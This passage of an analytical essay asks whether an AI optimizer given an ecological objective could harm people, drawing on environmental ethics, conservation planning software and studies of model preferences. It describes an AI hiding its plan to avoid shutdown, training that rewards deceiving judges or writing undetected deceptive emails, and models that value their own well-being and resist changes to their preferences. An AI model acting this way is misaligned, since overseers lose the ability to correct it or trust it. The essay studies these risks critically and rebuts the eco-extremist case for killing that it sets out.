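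None of the four objectives contains a term that expresses dislike of people. The harm comes from what the formulas leave out or undervalue.

Russell's remedy is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want and treat their words and actions as evidence. Suppose a planner thinks the weight on human benefit is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.6. If it cannot find out which, its best option is to use the average, 0.35, which gives people 29 per cent of the land. That is wrong in either case, because the best share is about 4 per cent at the lower weight and 50 per cent at the higher one. If it can ask people, it has a reason to do so before it moves anyone. Such a machine also has an incentive to let people switch it off, because their wish to do so is evidence that it is making a mistake.

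This remedy is hard to carry out. Russell notes that people often act against their own preferences, and that a machine might change those preferences to make them easier to satisfy. An ecological holist would object that a machine designed this way would protect a forest only as much as people want it protected.

### A real conservation planner

CAPTAIN (Conservation Area Prioritisation Through Artificial Intelligence) is software that recommends which areas to protect and in what order. It is an optimizer with an ecological objective, though far more limited than Russell's imaginary machines. It learns by trying plans in a simulation and adjusting towards those that earn more reward. In *Beyond Expected Value*, Quintero Ossa, Silvestro and colleagues (2026) tested new ways of training it on data about 583 marine species around New Zealand.

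In the main version, the system chooses 50 cells of a map to protect at each of 340 steps, which uses up its budget of 17,000 cells. It uses projections of where each species could live as the climate changes, along with each species' extinction risk. CAPTAIN's original reward combined changes in extinction risk with a penalty for cost. The new reward compares the ecological value of the chosen cells with the average for the cells still available, so choosing at random earns about zero. A hard limit, separate from the reward, enforces the budget.

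The researchers changed the reward because their new training method could learn very little from the old one. As they describe it, the new reward measures only ecological value and the limit counts only cells, so a cell in a busy fishing ground would count the same toward the limit as a cell in an empty stretch of sea. Harm to people can evidently disappear from an objective for purely technical reasons, without anyone deciding that it matters less.

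In the simulation, 102 of the 583 species ended up vulnerable, endangered or critically endangered without any protection, compared with between 11 and 27 under the trained versions of the system. Each trained version came from a single training run, and the figures depend on the system's own model of habitats under one climate scenario. They show that the system is good at its objective within that model, but they don't measure how many species it would save in the sea.

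*Using Artificial Intelligence to Optimize Ecological Restoration for Climate and Biodiversity* extends CAPTAIN to ecological restoration, with a model that represents people more fully. The model treats settlements, roads, farming, logging, fishing and mining as "disturbance". The system chooses where to reduce disturbance so that nature can recover, over 30 steps that may stand for years. The model also includes the direct cost of restoration and the opportunity cost, such as farming that has to stop.

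People therefore appear in the model both as a pressure on wildlife and as a cost of relieving that pressure. If a developer removed the costs and any limit on area, people would appear only as a pressure. The best plan would then probably resemble the first row of the table, even though nobody involved was hostile to farmers.

CAPTAIN is safe mainly because it can only select areas on a map. It cannot evict anyone, earn money or interfere with its own shutdown. Quintero Ossa and colleagues intend such tools to inform human decision-makers, and note that actually protecting an area takes legal and political steps that the model leaves out. Officials could still deprive fishers of their livelihoods by adopting a plan that ignored their losses, but the fishers could object before it took effect.

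### From conclusion to action

Most people with radical opinions, like Pentti Linkola, never act on them. An ideal maximizer always acts on its conclusions because it is designed to choose whichever available action scores highest, even if that action leaves people no land.

Fear of prison, disgust at killing and the disapproval of friends can keep a person from acting on a belief. They would restrain a maximizer only if they affected its score. The threat of shutdown might affect the score, but that would give the system as much reason to hide its plan as to abandon it.

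A lack of means can stop a machine as well as a person, and a program that only recommends marine reserves has very little power. Nobody had any reason to give Linkola the means to carry out his ideas, but people build optimizers to get things done, so they often connect them to money, equipment or other software.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has objected that a program clever enough to subvert human society would have to understand the problems it was causing. Russell answers that the program might understand them, but they would not count as problems for it if its objective left them out. Knowing that a plan would kill millions would usually give a person a strong reason to stop, but it would only make such a program's forecast more accurate.

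An optimizer without human motives can therefore still be dangerous. But this also makes the comparison with eco-extremists less useful, because the danger does not depend on eco-extremism. Russell's book describes a machine that has to find a cure for cancer as quickly as possible and gives every living person tumours so that it can test drugs on them. That objective has nothing to do with ecology, but the failure is the same. The optimizer that counts only species has no side constraint, like the cockroach argument, but it involves no judgement that humans are a plague.

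### Whether real systems are maximizers

An obvious objection is that real AI systems do not maximize a single objective. A language model has no written objective. Its developers adjust billions of numbers inside it until it does well in training, and it develops habits that worked there. A program rewarded for finding rare plants in photographs may learn to look for purple flowers. In a country where the rare plants are yellow, it will keep looking for purple ones, even though this no longer earns any reward.

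Developers also get rid of systems that visibly hurt people. A system would gain from seizing all the land only if it overcame all resistance, and it would lose everything if it failed. Long before any AI could defeat humanity, developers would have selected many generations of systems for doing useful work without hurting anyone. The resulting tendencies might well persist in more powerful systems.

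Even CAPTAIN is not an ideal maximizer. Quintero Ossa and colleagues trained two versions of it with the same reward, changing only how each version estimated future rewards. The two versions chose areas that differed by 48 per cent, and one never reached the other's level of reward.

Cold Takes replies that training by trial and error can produce dangerous aims that nobody wrote down. Suppose a human judge rewards a system for answers that seem correct. Whenever the judge is mistaken, the system gets more reward for repeating the mistake than for correcting it. Over many such cases, training favours the rule "say what the judge will believe" over "tell the truth". Similarly, if a company punishes only the deceptive emails it discovers, the system may learn to write deceptive emails that the company won't discover. Removing visibly harmful systems could therefore leave concealed harm in place,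 though this argument doesn't show how often that would happen.

An optimizer also doesn't have to be perfect to do serious harm. Suppose people use half the land, and an optimizer that counts only species stops searching when it finds a good enough plan, which cuts their share to a fifth. The plan falls well short of the optimizer's maximum but still takes more than half of people's land. The objection is therefore a better reason to doubt that an AI would exterminate people than to doubt that it would badly hurt some of them.

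### Whether nature would survive

Another objection is that a misaligned AI, one whose aims differ from what people intended, would probably destroy nature too. Energy and raw materials are useful for almost any goal, and forests occupy land and absorb sunlight that a powerful AI could use for something else. If it removed people because they were in its way, it would probably remove forests for the same reason. An AI that removed people but preserved nature would require an unusual mistake, in which developers succeeded in making it value nature but failed to make it value people.

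This is a good reason not to picture dangerous AI in general as an eco-extremist. It applies less to an AI deliberately given an ecological objective, because its developers would already have done half of what the peculiar mistake requires. A concentration of carbon dioxide or a count of species is also much easier to specify than everything people need. Even so, the AI might protect only the quantity it was told to measure. In the ocean example, the AI restores the pH, but the fish may suffocate along with the people.

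An AI that valued nature might protect people as part of it, but *If Anyone Builds It* doubts that it would leave them as they are. Human conservationists with better technology might alter screwworm flies, whose larvae eat living animals, so that the larvae caused less pain. Similarly, an AI that found some human states of mind objectionable might breed people who had no loneliness or music.

### Whether cheaper remedies would be enough

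Russell told the BBC that his climate system would decide "the easiest way" was to get rid of all human beings, as Wells reported in *Could asking A.I. the wrong question lead to humanity's downfall?* This is the least convincing part of the story, because killing eight billion people who resist would be a vast and risky project. A system capable of it could presumably build clean power stations and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, and people would help.

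Easier remedies are more likely to keep people safe if the objective can be fully met. Once carbon dioxide has returned to its preindustrial level, harming people achieves nothing more, although a deadline might rule out the slower remedies. In the worked example, the number of species keeps rising as people lose land, until they have none left. An optimizer might begin with measures that hurt nobody, such as better farming that frees land for wildlife, but after those ran out it could improve its score only by taking land that people needed. Even a fixed target can become open-ended if the system tries to make success as certain as possible, because there is always some chance that people will start burning coal again.

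The harm also depends on whose losses the objective includes. A planner that ignored what fishers lose would close a village's fishing ground whenever that was even slightly better for fish than closing a patch of sea that no one fishes.

Machines may have easier ways to harm people than violence. Russell thinks it would be much easier for them to persuade people to have fewer children than to use force, because people spend hours every day in contact with machines that control much of what they read and watch. This would inadvertently bring about the human extinction that anti-natalist philosophers want, and people might not notice for decades that anything was wrong.

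## Adding up individuals and valuing wholes

An optimizer that counts only species takes people's last land because its objective doesn't include people. A person, or a language-model agent reasoning from principles, would need an argument to reach the same result. The usual argument combines aggregation, which adds up what individuals gain and lose, with ecological holism, which values a species or an ecosystem in its own right. The two are easy to confuse, but they often support opposite actions, and even together they don't justify killing anyone without further premises about people.

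### Sums and wholes

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded utilitarianism, thought a community's interest was the sum of its members' interests. In his 1980 paper "Animal Liberation: A Triangular Affair", the American philosopher J. Baird Callicott argued that even a person's good is not the sum of what is good for each part of the body. Vigorous exercise strains some parts of the body and shortens the lives of some cells, but it is good for the person. Callicott thought the good of a society or an ecosystem can likewise differ from the total good of its parts.

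An aggregator ranks outcomes by a sum, *u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ, where each *u* measures how well one individual's life goes. A holist ranks them by a property of the whole, such as whether a species still exists, and that property can stay the same while thousands of individuals die. *Order Theoretic Properties of Holistic Ethical Theories* (Martin, 1991) uses abstract algebra to analyse this kind of structural difference between holistic theories and older ones such as utilitarianism.

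Callicott gives the example of a farmer who lets dairy cows into a wood on a steep slope above a trout stream. The cows enjoy the shade and the varied food, but they ruin the native plants, the soil and the stream. Someone concerned with the cows' comfort might approve, whereas a holist would object. Callicott also uses the example of the lynx, which kills other animals and often toys with them first. A consistent follower of Bentham might therefore prefer a world with fewer lynx, while a holist wants to protect them because they are rare and important to the community they live in.

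Holists can add things up too. An optimizer that maximizes the number of species adds up species much as a utilitarian adds up people. The most extreme conclusion, that humanity should disappear, depends on this kind of addition. If every species counts once, humanity is one species among millions, and its extinction is as great a loss as any other species' extinction. Only the combined loss of the other species it threatens could outweigh that loss. The cockroach argument therefore counts species, as a holist would, but reaches its conclusion by adding them up.

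### The land ethic and the charge of fascism

Callicott was defending the land ethic of Aldo Leopold, an American conservationist whose *A Sand County Almanac* appeared in 1949, a year after his death. Leopold wanted people to see themselves as members of a community that includes soils, waters, plants and animals. In his summary, actions are right if they help keep this "biotic community" whole, stable and beautiful, and wrong if they do the opposite. Leopold hunted and saw no conflict with his ethic. Callicott added that killing deer might be a duty where too many were damaging the land.

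In 1980 Callicott applied the same reasoning to people. He wrote that the preciousness of an individual deer is "inversely proportional to the population of the species", and that environmentalists reluctantly apply this logic to humans. He suggested that there should perhaps be about twice as many people as bears, and called the actual human population, then more than four billion, a disaster for the biotic community. PEPED's *Extract 1* explains that in this version of the land ethic, only the community has value in itself, and its members matter for what they contribute to it.

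Taken literally, Callicott's remark implies that an individual is worth 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of living members of its species. With eight billion people and 200 owls of some species, one owl would be worth 40 million people. If only eight owls were left, each would be worth a billion people, the figure in Fleming's account of Linkola's logic.

Under this formula, the total value of any species is *N* × 1/*N*, which is always 1. Each death raises the value of the survivors, so the total stays the same until the last one dies. Someone could kill nearly all of humanity without destroying any value. Callicott offered no formula and probably did not mean this, but a developer who turned his remark into an objective would have to decide what he did mean.

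In 1983 the philosopher Tom Regan, a defender of animal rights, called the land ethic a kind of "environmental fascism" because it seemed to require sacrificing individuals for the good of the whole. A year later, William Aiken argued that the land ethic would make it a duty to eliminate 90 per cent of humanity. Both drew out these implications to discredit the view.

Regan's phrase is easily confused with ecofascism, the far-right ideology of race and nature. Hassan (2021) separates the two in *Inherit the Wasteland*. Regan objects to overriding fundamental rights, such as the rights to life and to have children, for the sake of the environment, and Hassan considers this a fair worry about holism. But holism does not logically lead to racial politics, because nothing in it favours one race or nation over another. It might still attract people inclined toward such politics, but Hassan points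 out that this is a psychological claim that needs evidence.

The charge also depends on what kind of whole the holist values. Hassan describes the philosopher Eric Katz's distinction between seeing nature as a community and seeing it as an organism. If nature is like a community, its members can matter individually, as citizens do. If it is like an organism, only the whole matters, and any part is replaceable as long as the whole keeps working. An AI that valued an ecosystem as an organism might see no loss in replacing a wild bee with a machine that pollinated the same flowers, or in removing people if the ecosystem worked better without them.

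### Callicott's reply

Callicott later repudiated many conclusions of his 1980 essay, which Jamieson (1997) called influential. He agreed that if the land ethic required mass killing, people would have to reject it as monstrous, but in *The land ethic* he denies that it does. Leopold had described the stages of ethical development as "accretions", or additions. A woman who becomes a citizen of a republic still has duties to her children. In the same way, someone who accepts duties to the biotic community still has to respect human rights.

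Adding duties creates conflicts, so Callicott proposed two principles for settling them. The first gives priority to duties from older and closer communities, so family usually comes before country and people come before ecosystems. The second gives priority to stronger interests. Parents may feed their own children before a neighbour's, but they shouldn't buy their children luxuries while the neighbour's go hungry.

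Callicott's main example is the northern spotted owl, which lives in the old forests of the American Pacific Northwest. The philosopher Gary Varner had imagined a referendum on logging restrictions there that would save the owl but put 10,000 loggers out of work. Varner thought that Callicott's ethic would require a vote for the loggers, as members of the closer community. Callicott disagreed, arguing that the extinction of the owl and the destruction of the forest are worse than the loss of jobs, for which society can compensate the loggers. But if the choice were between cutting down millions of ancient trees and killing thousands of loggers, he would spare the loggers.

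Callicott gives individual lives similar protection when the whole is a nation. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a young man in occupied France must either stay with his mother or leave to fight for the Free French. Callicott thinks the man should go, since the survival of France matters more than his mother's despair. But if she were Jewish and needed him to hide her from the Nazis, Callicott thinks he should stay, because her life would take precedence over his duty to France, even with the nation's existence in danger.

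Callicott's later position therefore does not support eco-extremism. However, *On Callicott's Second-Order Principles* (2005) objects that he never explained clearly how to identify and compare communities, so the principle of closeness does not determine whose claims come first. The principle of strength is similarly incomplete, because Callicott compares the extinction of the owl to genocide but gives no scale for weighing an extinction against a number of human deaths.

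According to Hassan, critics such as Y. S. Lo also object that this repair borrows ideas from outside holism. That matters to philosophers who want a unified theory, but AI developers have less reason to care, because a mixed set of values that protects people is better than a purely holistic one that does not.

A more serious problem for AI is that Callicott's reply assumes a human agent. He builds on Charles Darwin's account of ethics, in which affection begins between parents and offspring and extends to the tribe, the nation and all people. Humans belong to human communities from birth, but an AI has no parents or tribe, and the biosphere is far older than humanity, so it is unclear which community an AI should consider older and closer. A developer could tell the AI to put duties to people first, but people's protection would then depend on that instruction, and Callicott's argument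 would give the AI no reason to accept it.

### The separateness of persons

It can make sense for a man to have a painful operation now to be healthy later, because he gets the benefit himself. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls argued that utilitarianism wrongly extends this reasoning to a whole society, where one person may suffer the loss and another enjoy the gain. He concluded that utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons.

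Robert Nozick developed this objection in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that sacrificing one person for others benefits only those other people, because there is no larger social being to receive the benefit. He concluded that rights are side constraints on what anyone may do, not goals to promote. A goal of minimizing murders could justify one murder that prevented two, while a side constraint against murder would forbid it.

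This objection applies to holism as well as aggregation. Callicott's comparison with exercise relies on the fact that a cell, unlike a person, has no life of its own to care about. He also compared the land ethic with Plato's *Republic*, in which the good of the city requires killing babies born without the state's approval and denying medicine to the chronically ill. Callicott meant to show that holism had a respectable precedent, but the comparison also illustrates what can happen to individuals when only the good of the whole protects them.

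A holist can accept the separateness of persons. Someone can consistently believe that a species has value of its own and that nobody may kill a person to save it. But Nozick left open whether side constraints still hold when breaking them would avert a moral catastrophe. An eco-extremist might argue that mass extinction is one, so if a constraint has an exception for such catastrophes, how well it protects people depends on how the exception is worded.

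### The last 200 owls

Floodwater is rushing towards a forest where the last 200 owls of a species live. An engineer could open a gate and send the water into a village of 1,000 people instead. Nobody can evacuate either place, and the flood will kill everything in its path. To compare welfare, suppose a person's life counts as 1 and an owl's as 0.1.

| Rule | Loss if the gate stays shut | Loss if the gate opens | Decision |
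|---|---|---|---|
| Minimize the total loss of welfare | 200 × 0.1 = 20 | 1,000 × 1 = 1,000 | Keep it shut |
| Save the species, whatever else happens | 1 species | No species | Open it and kill the people |
| Save the species, but never kill people | 1 species | Forbidden | Keep it shut |

Only the rule based solely on species survival requires sacrificing the village. It would also require sacrificing a city of ten million, because the species count would be the same. Human deaths would affect the decision only if they threatened humanity's survival as a species.

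Adding up welfare favours the owls only if each owl counts more than five times as much as a person. If the engineer also counts small mammals, losing the owls might even increase the total, since each owl eats hundreds of them. Adding up individual welfare is therefore a poor way to argue for saving a rare species.

The result is less certain if the engineer counts future generations. Suppose that 20 new owls would reach adulthood each year for 10,000 years. Those 200,000 owls would be worth 20,000 on this scale, far more than the 1,000 villagers. The villagers would have had descendants too, but other families might make up the lost population, and other birds might take the owls' place. An aggregator who looks far enough ahead could favor either the owls or the villagers, depending on guesses about distant populations.

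The side constraint also has a gap, because a rule against killing people does not require the engineer to rescue them. Suppose the water is heading for the village and the engineer can divert it into the owls' forest. An engineer who follows the rule but otherwise cares only about species would leave the gate shut and let the villagers drown. Protecting the villagers in both cases requires either recognising a duty to rescue people or giving their lives enough weight. Callicott's principles would favour the villagers in both cases, if we treat their lives as he treats the loggers'.

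### Four premises, tested on Linkola

To justify sacrificing the village, or humanity, an eco-extremist needs four premises about value:

1. Value lies in wholes, such as species, ecosystems or the biosphere.
2. Human lives have no independent weight, or too little.
3. No side constraint protects people.
4. The whole outranks everything else.

Without the premise about wholes, the argument has no whole whose value could justify killing. If human lives have enough weight, the villagers outweigh the owls, and if a side constraint protects the villagers, it forbids killing them however little their lives weigh. The last premise is necessary because something other than human life, such as justice, freedom or knowledge, might also count against the killing. The argument also needs the factual premise that killing people would save the whole and that nothing milder would.

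Pentti Linkola, who wanted someone to reduce the human population by force, seems to have accepted all four. The premise about wholes is the easiest to defend. Many conservationists share it, and Fleming found that environmental activists have almost never killed anyone. But holists disagree about which whole matters. *Environmental Ethics and Linkola's Ecofascism* (2014) describes self-proclaimed ecofascists as people who put the ecosphere (the whole living world) first and almost entirely devalue species and individuals. On that view, an owl species would matter only for what it contributed to the ecosphere, and 200 owls probably contribute little. The claim that one owl outweighs a billion people holds only if each species has enormous value of its own.

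Linkola gave individual human lives little weight because people are not scarce. Quotewise, a collection of quotations, attributes to him the view that every birth slightly lowers the value of every human in the world. This is close to what Callicott wrote in 1980. Scarcity is a good reason to protect an owl if the aim is to preserve its species, because each death brings extinction closer. But a larger population is a bad reason to value each person less, since a murder today is no less serious than one in 1960, when the world had fewer than half as many people. Linkola would have denied this, but the passage contains no argument beyond the statement that his view is "lucid" and "obvious" to him.

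Dony and Maharani report that Linkola rejected human rights and individual freedoms because he considered them a cause of the destruction of nature. This is at best an argument for restricting particular freedoms, such as the freedom to burn coal or to have many children. Linkola also rejected the right not to be killed, although respecting that right destroys no forests. In 1994 he said that he would press a button to sacrifice himself without hesitating if it meant that millions of people would die. Asked in 2007 why he had never become a terrorist, he said that he lacked the ability and the courage. If that was true, he did not refrain because of a side constraint.

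Linkola's support for the final premise is mostly assertion. Quarterly Review's *Apocalypse, When?* quotes his demand that the number of people already born be "violently reduced", by any means possible. Someone can believe extinction is a terrible loss and still refuse some means of preventing it, just as a parent may love a child more than anything and still refuse to kill a stranger to get organs the child needs. *Environmental Ethics and Linkola's Ecofascism* judges his arguments neither sound nor documented. They fail at the steps about people, which leaves intact the claim that nature has value.

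### How the premises could enter an AI's values

An AI could end up with Linkola's premises in its values without being persuaded by him, because a developer forgot something, wrote a bad formula or trained the system badly.

| Premise | By omission | By a written formula | By training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value lies in wholes | No, someone must include it | Easily, as a count of species | Yes, from texts or principles that value ecosystems |
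| Human lives weigh too little | Yes, if the objective leaves them out | Yes, if their weight is too small | Yes, as a trade-off nobody chose |
| No side constraint protects people | Yes, an optimizer has none unless someone adds it | Yes, if enough gain can offset any loss | Yes, if training never teaches the limit or weakens it |
| The whole outranks everything else | Yes, if the objective has only one term | Yes, if its weight overwhelms the rest | Only if training also suppresses other values |

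An optimizer can acquire some of these premises more easily than others. A developer who writes "maximize the number of surviving species" deliberately supplies only the first, and the other three follow because the objective contains nothing else. An optimizer can therefore lack any commitment to human rights from the start, without having to reject them as Linkola did.

A language-model agent is different because it learns from text in which people value human lives, promises and freedom. Teaching it to care about ecosystems adds one value to many others. It would acquire the whole set of premises only if something also weakened its concern for people and its limits on harming them. Training could weaken both by accident, for example if it rewarded the agent for protecting habitats and never tested what the agent would do to the people living in them.

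Written principles can block some of these routes. *Positive Alignment* proposes that AI systems should support both "human and ecological flourishing" while remaining safe and cooperative. It warns against treating well-being as a single objective to maximize, which would help exclude the premise that one whole outranks everything else. But it doesn't say whether human or ecological flourishing should prevail in a case like the owls', so much depends on what "safe" rules out.

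Hou and Green (2023), in *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment*, rank nature lower. They derive five values from what humans need in order to exist: survival, sustainable existence across generations, society, education and truth. They argue that people should protect the environment so that future generations can live, and they include the United Nations' goals for life on land and in the sea under sustainable existence. An AI with these values would have no reason to sacrifice a village to save an owl. It might also let the owl disappear if people could manage without it, which a holist would consider a serious mistake.

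People can care about what happens after they die, as anyone who writes a will does. A person can therefore consistently prefer a future with forests and no people, though that preference may be terrible. Hou and Green overlook this when they argue that it is absurd to value human extinction because nobody would be left to value anything.

Another weakness of Hou and Green's five foundational values is that they do not protect individuals. Hou and Green apply the values to groups of people, and they note that individuals may die in war to protect others. An AI that cared only about the survival of humanity as a whole could sacrifice 1,000 villagers as readily as one that cared only about owls. Hou and Green expect developers to add more specific rules, such as not doing things that harm, and those rules would have to protect individuals.

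### How models trade lives

A language model can behave as if it places a weight on human life even if nobody programmed one. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tried to measure such weights in 23 models. The researchers described two outcomes, such as receiving a kayak and a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and made the model choose one. From many choices among 500 outcomes, they estimated a utility for each outcome, a number that is higher the more the model tends to prefer it.

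Larger models had more orderly preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The largest models also chose the outcome with the highest estimated utility more than 60 per cent of the time when they answered open questions in their own words. This suggests that the preferences are more than noise, though answering a questionnaire is different from acting.

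The researchers compared lives by asking about different numbers of people from different countries, and found that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. It also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. The same model might deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked directly. If such a weight can emerge without anyone choosing it, too much weight on nature or too little on people might emerge in the same way.

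The figure of ten to one needs careful interpretation. The researchers fitted a curve to the utility of *N* lives in each country:

utility = *a* ln(*N*) + *b*

Here *a* measures how much the number of lives matters, and *b* is the country's starting level. On this curve, going from one life to ten adds as much utility as going from 100 to 1,000. A utilitarian who adds up lives would count the second gain as 100 times larger. The curve often fitted very well, which suggests that these models do not simply add up lives.

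The curve can also exaggerate a small bias. If *a* is the same for two countries and their starting levels differ by *d*, the exchange rate is e^(*d*/*a*). If *d* and *a* are both 0.5, one life in the favoured country is worth about 2.7 in the other. If *d* stays the same but *a* is 0.22, the rate is nearly ten. The preference between the countries is the same in both cases, but the second model is less sensitive to the number of lives. A rate of ten to one may therefore reflect low sensitivity to quantity as much as a very low value placed on American lives.

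The study also forces a choice, so a model that values two lives equally must still pick one, and it may pick on irrelevant grounds, such as which country seems to need more help. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its rates may not hold for current models. The study gives good reason to check for hidden trade-offs, but it is weak evidence of their exact size.

As models became more capable, most came to disfavour outcomes that would give an AI coercive power (power based on physical force), although some capable models were exceptions. This trend is reassuring because an eco-extremist AI would probably need such power. It is less reassuring that larger models were also less favourable to having their preferences changed in future. However, the researchers did not find models actively resisting changes, and they showed that further training can alter these preferences. When they trained a small model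 to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, its agreement with the assembly rose from 73 to 91 per cent.

The study included animal species among the things it compared, but as numbers of animals, so it measured how a model trades individuals, which is a question about aggregation. To detect holism, a researcher could ask about the deaths of 200 owls twice, once when thousands of the species survive elsewhere and once when none do. A model that only added up the owls alive now would treat the two losses as equal, while a holist would consider the second much worse. The researcher could then ask the model to choose between the last 200 owls and one person, and keep adding endangered species to the owls' side. If the model eventually gave up the person, it would place a finite weight on human life, however large. If it refused at every number, it might have a side constraint.

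## Urgency and the case for drastic action

Even someone who accepts a side constraint against killing may think that an emergency suspends it. Nozick left that possibility open, and the argument from urgency relies on it:

1. A threshold is near.
2. Nobody can undo the damage once the world has crossed it.
3. Ordinary means, such as persuasion, laws and new technology, are too slow.
4. So the ordinary limits on what people may do to one another lapse.

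People who believe that ordinary means are too slow often feel despair, but a program could reach the same conclusion without it, by comparing the date when a rainforest will collapse with the date when a logging ban will take effect.

Urgency sometimes does justify drastic action. A firefighter may break down a stranger's door if the house would burn before anyone found the owner, but she may not throw a bystander into the fire, even if that would slow it. The owner can replace the door, and in general an emergency justifies only harm that someone can repair or compensate for. Radical environmentalists seem to have drawn a similar line, since even those who thought catastrophe was close mostly went no further than sabotage.

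The argument therefore justifies killing only if the limit on killing has an exception for such cases, and if killing would in fact work and nothing milder would.

### The lifeboat argument

The American ecologist Garrett Hardin made a famous argument of this kind in *Living on a lifeboat* (1974), which compared each rich nation to a lifeboat. Fifty people sit in a boat with room for sixty, and a hundred more are swimming around it. If the passengers take everyone in, the boat sinks and all 150 drown. If they take in ten, they lose their safety margin. Hardin recommended admitting nobody and used the comparison to oppose food aid and immigration.

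Hardin's lifeboat argument contains every step of the urgency argument. He thought people had already exceeded the land's carrying capacity, though he admitted that the exact limit was debatable. In his metaphor, taking on too many swimmers sinks the lifeboat, and that loss is permanent. He attributed "incrementalism", or reform by small steps, to a fear of decisive action. He granted that turning the swimmers away was unjust but concluded that survival demanded it.

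Hardin argued for refusing to rescue people, on behalf of the passengers and their grandchildren. Pentti Linkola went further. In a 1994 profile quoted in the blog post *RIP Pentti Linkola*, he described a ship with 100 passengers and a lifeboat that holds ten. People who love life, he said, "use axes to chop off the extra hands hanging on the gunwale". He wanted to end foreign aid and asylum so that millions would die, and then to find some way of getting rid of billions more. Killing a swimmer is different from failing to save him, so someone could accept everything in Hardin's essay and still reject Linkola's position.

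Hardin's own numbers don't support turning everyone away, because the boat has ten empty places. The swimmers could draw lots, which answers his question of how to choose ten people out of a hundred. His other reason for refusing them was that the empty places provide a safety margin. If the boat is perfectly safe with 50 people aboard, turning away ten swimmers means ten certain deaths, while admitting them puts 60 lives at risk. Refusal then saves more lives on average only if the boat has more than a one in six chance of sinking with the ten extra passengers. Hardin gave no estimate of that chance.

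A country also differs from a boat because the number of people its land can support depends on how they farm it and how much each of them consumes. Rich countries could have made room for more people by consuming less. Countries also trade with each other, so some of the rich countries' supplies came from poor ones. Science for the People's *Hardin's Lifeboat Adrift* called Hardin's ecological analysis scientifically wrong and his conclusions a political doctrine. Mandle (2004), in *Lifeboat Ethics*, complained that Hardin declared blame irrelevant and then almost at once wrote of "slovenly rulers" who would fail to save food for bad years.

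Events since 1974 have counted against the claim that ordinary means were too slow. Many people hoped that birth rates in poor countries would fall as incomes rose. Hardin (1974), in the Psychology Today version of *Lifeboat Ethics*, instead calculated what would happen if seven countries, including Colombia, Thailand and Pakistan, kept doubling their combined population of 210 million every 21 years. At that rate they would have had about 1.1 billion people by 2024, but they had just under 600 million. He also warned that India might reach 1.2 billion people in 28 years, and it had a little over one billion in 2001. He conceded that trends might change, but he didn't expect the change to help. Birth rates fell across most of the world, and in most countries nobody was forced to have fewer children.

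Eight billion people are still doing great damage, as an ecologist could point out, but that doesn't support the argument that there was no time for milder measures. Linkola could also reply that slower growth didn't matter, since he thought there were already two and a half times as many people as the earth could support. In that case the population had passed the threshold, and his argument relied less on urgency than on how little he valued human lives.

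Hardin saw that urgency can replace an argument. When supporters of a world food bank spoke of an emergency, he objected that the word can short-circuit "the search for a rational justification". He wanted them to explain what made the situation an emergency and why nobody had prepared for it. His own claim that survival demands the ethics of a lifeboat needs the same explanation.

### Irreversible harm on both sides

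In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, the economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a wild area when development is permanent and nobody yet knows how valuable the area would be if left alone. Suppose a company wants to flood a valley for a hydroelectric dam. If it waits a year, it can still build the dam, but if it builds now and botanists then discover that a plant in the valley could have treated a disease, nobody can bring the plant back.

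Waiting therefore has an extra value, because the company can use what it learns. This holds even if the company doesn't mind risk and cares only about the average result. The OECD calls this quasi-option value, meaning the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. If nobody will know more about the valley next year, the delay has no such value.

This reasoning favours protecting a species when people can wait. People who argue from urgency use it as a reason for haste, since extinction is permanent. But death is permanent too, and so are many effects of coercion, such as a forced sterilisation or the break-up of a village after an eviction. The OECD points out more generally that a policy's costs can be as irreversible as the benefits it protects. When the disaster and the remedy are both irreversible, the decision depends on how soon the disaster might come,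 how much people could learn before then, and how bad each outcome would be.

### What a year's delay is worth

Suppose that an ecosystem will collapse sooner or later unless someone acts, and that its collapse would cost 100. Drastic action now would certainly prevent the collapse but would cost people 30. Scientists are testing a mild remedy that costs 2. If everyone waits a year, there is an even chance of learning that the remedy will do. Otherwise the authorities take the drastic action after all. The danger of waiting is that the ecosystem may collapse during the year, with probability *p*:

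cost of waiting = 100*p* + (1 − *p*)(½ × 2 + ½ × 30) = 16 + 84*p*

Acting now leads to a loss of 30. Waiting leads to an average loss of 24.4 if the yearly risk is 10 per cent, and 37 if it is 25 per cent. Waiting is therefore the better choice only if the yearly risk is below one in six, or about 17 per cent.

Urgency can therefore be a good reason to act, but it is hard to judge, because well-informed people could easily disagree about whether the risk of ecological collapse is 10 or 25 per cent. If the risk is 10 per cent but the authorities believe it is 25 and act immediately, they are certain to inflict a harm of 30 on people. If they had waited, the average harm from drastic action would have been only 13.5, because there was a good chance they would never need it.

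The example also assumes that drastic action works. If it had a 50 per cent chance of preventing the collapse, the average loss from acting now would be 80, and waiting would be better unless the yearly risk was above 66 per cent. An eco-extremist who wants to kill for the biosphere would need strong evidence that the killing would succeed, as well as evidence that time was short.

The result depends even more on how much weight the harm to people gets. Suppose that the 100 consists entirely of losses to nature, and that drastic action again works for certain:

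| Cost assigned to the harm to people | Yearly risk above which drastic action wins |
|---|---|
| 60 | 42% |
| 30 | 17% |
| 15 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.5% |
| 0 | Any risk at all |

If an objective gives no weight to harm to people, drastic action carries no penalty, and any risk in waiting is a reason to act now. An optimizer with that objective would prefer drastic action to the mild remedy even with centuries to spare and no risk, because the mild remedy carries a penalty of 2. Teaching such a system to be patient would not fix the problem, because the harm comes from the objective, not from urgency.

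Urgency matters more for an AI that gives people a real but limited weight, because a higher estimate of the risk can lead it to harm them. A side constraint that forbids such harm without exception makes the estimate irrelevant to that choice. If the constraint lapses in emergencies, people's safety again depends on the AI's forecast and on whether anyone has given it a false one.

### Models under business pressure

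Researchers have begun to test whether pressure changes how language models treat nature. In *Beyond the greenwash*, Trent Northen and Mingxun Wang gave models operational decisions with at least one option that was good for everyone and at least one that did irreversible harm for a quick gain. They used 40 scenarios at each of six levels of pressure and scored the 22 in which the damage was irreversible. The model had to choose within 16 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

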